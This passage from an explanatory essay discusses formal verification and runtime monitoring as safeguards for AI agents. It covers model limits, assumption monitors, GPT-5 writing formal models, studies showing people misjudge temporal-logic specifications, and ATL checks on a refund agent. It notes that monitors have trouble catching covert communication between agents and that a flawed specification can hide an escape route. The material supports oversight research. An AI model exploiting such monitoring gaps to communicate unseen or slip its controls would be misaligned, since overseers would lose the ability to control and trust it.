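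Dickson also argues that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, are too complex to model. A proponent can answer that an AI could work only on tasks for which a good model exists, such as running a power grid or a factory, with a verified barrier between it and everything else. This would protect people from that system, but it gives up general-purpose agents, which companies are now deploying. The aircraft example suggests that even narrow tasks are still far from meeting this standard. It has two players, two choices per second and exact equations of motion, and the check still didn't get beyond five seconds.

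Even a good model can go out of date. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry recommend that designers identify the assumptions a proof makes about the environment and monitor them while the system runs. If an assumption fails, the system can raise an alarm or switch to a simpler and safer mode. This is practical for the overseer whose camera feed has to work, since a program can test the feed every second. It works less well for the assumption that two agents aren't communicating, because a monitor has to watch every channel they could use. The alarm must also come early enough for somebody to act on it.

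Finally, someone has to write the model. Proponents hope that AI will do much of this work, but Dickson doubts that it will help in time. The evidence is thin on both sides. When GPT-5 translated plans into formal models to judge whether the plans met their requirements, it scored 96.3% on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. But as Dantas and colleagues note, nobody checked whether the formal models captured what the plans meant. The method of Aruta and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it starts from an existing model.

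### Can people judge a specification?

A proof also shows only that a system meets its specification, so somebody has to confirm that the formula expresses what people want. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how well people do this. The 62 people they tested, some of them trained in formal methods, read sets of formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical limits on time and measurements. The participants had to decide whether the formulas would keep a simulated robot out of harm and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag.

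On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept the specifications they were shown, which helped them with valid ones and hurt them with invalid ones. Wrongly accepting a specification is worse for safety than wrongly rejecting one, because a proof based on an invalid specification gives false reassurance. People trained in formal methods were particularly likely to be overconfident.

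Better teaching has not yet solved the problem. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Isabelle Hurley, Rohan Paleja and colleagues had some participants practice actively with the formulas, with or without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither kind of practice made a significant difference.

Both studies used signal temporal logic and simple robot tasks, so the percentages don't apply directly to ATL. ATL is probably no easier to read, though, because a reader also has to track who chooses what, and in which order. For example, ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G F grant and ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F grant look almost the same but mean different things.

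People may not need to read formulas. In a 12-user study that Dantas and colleagues cite, a planning tool with a built-in model checker improved both people's plans and their satisfaction. Greenlight lists the calls that a new rule would block, so people can judge the rule by its consequences. Similarly, when a check on the refund agent fails, an ATL checker can return the run with two $600 refunds, and a manager will see the problem without knowing any logic.

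A successful check may produce no such run, so a mistake in the formula or the table can go unnoticed. A team can test the check by adding a known escape route to the model, such as opening the firewall in the table. If the verdict is still "safe", the formula doesn't express what the team meant.
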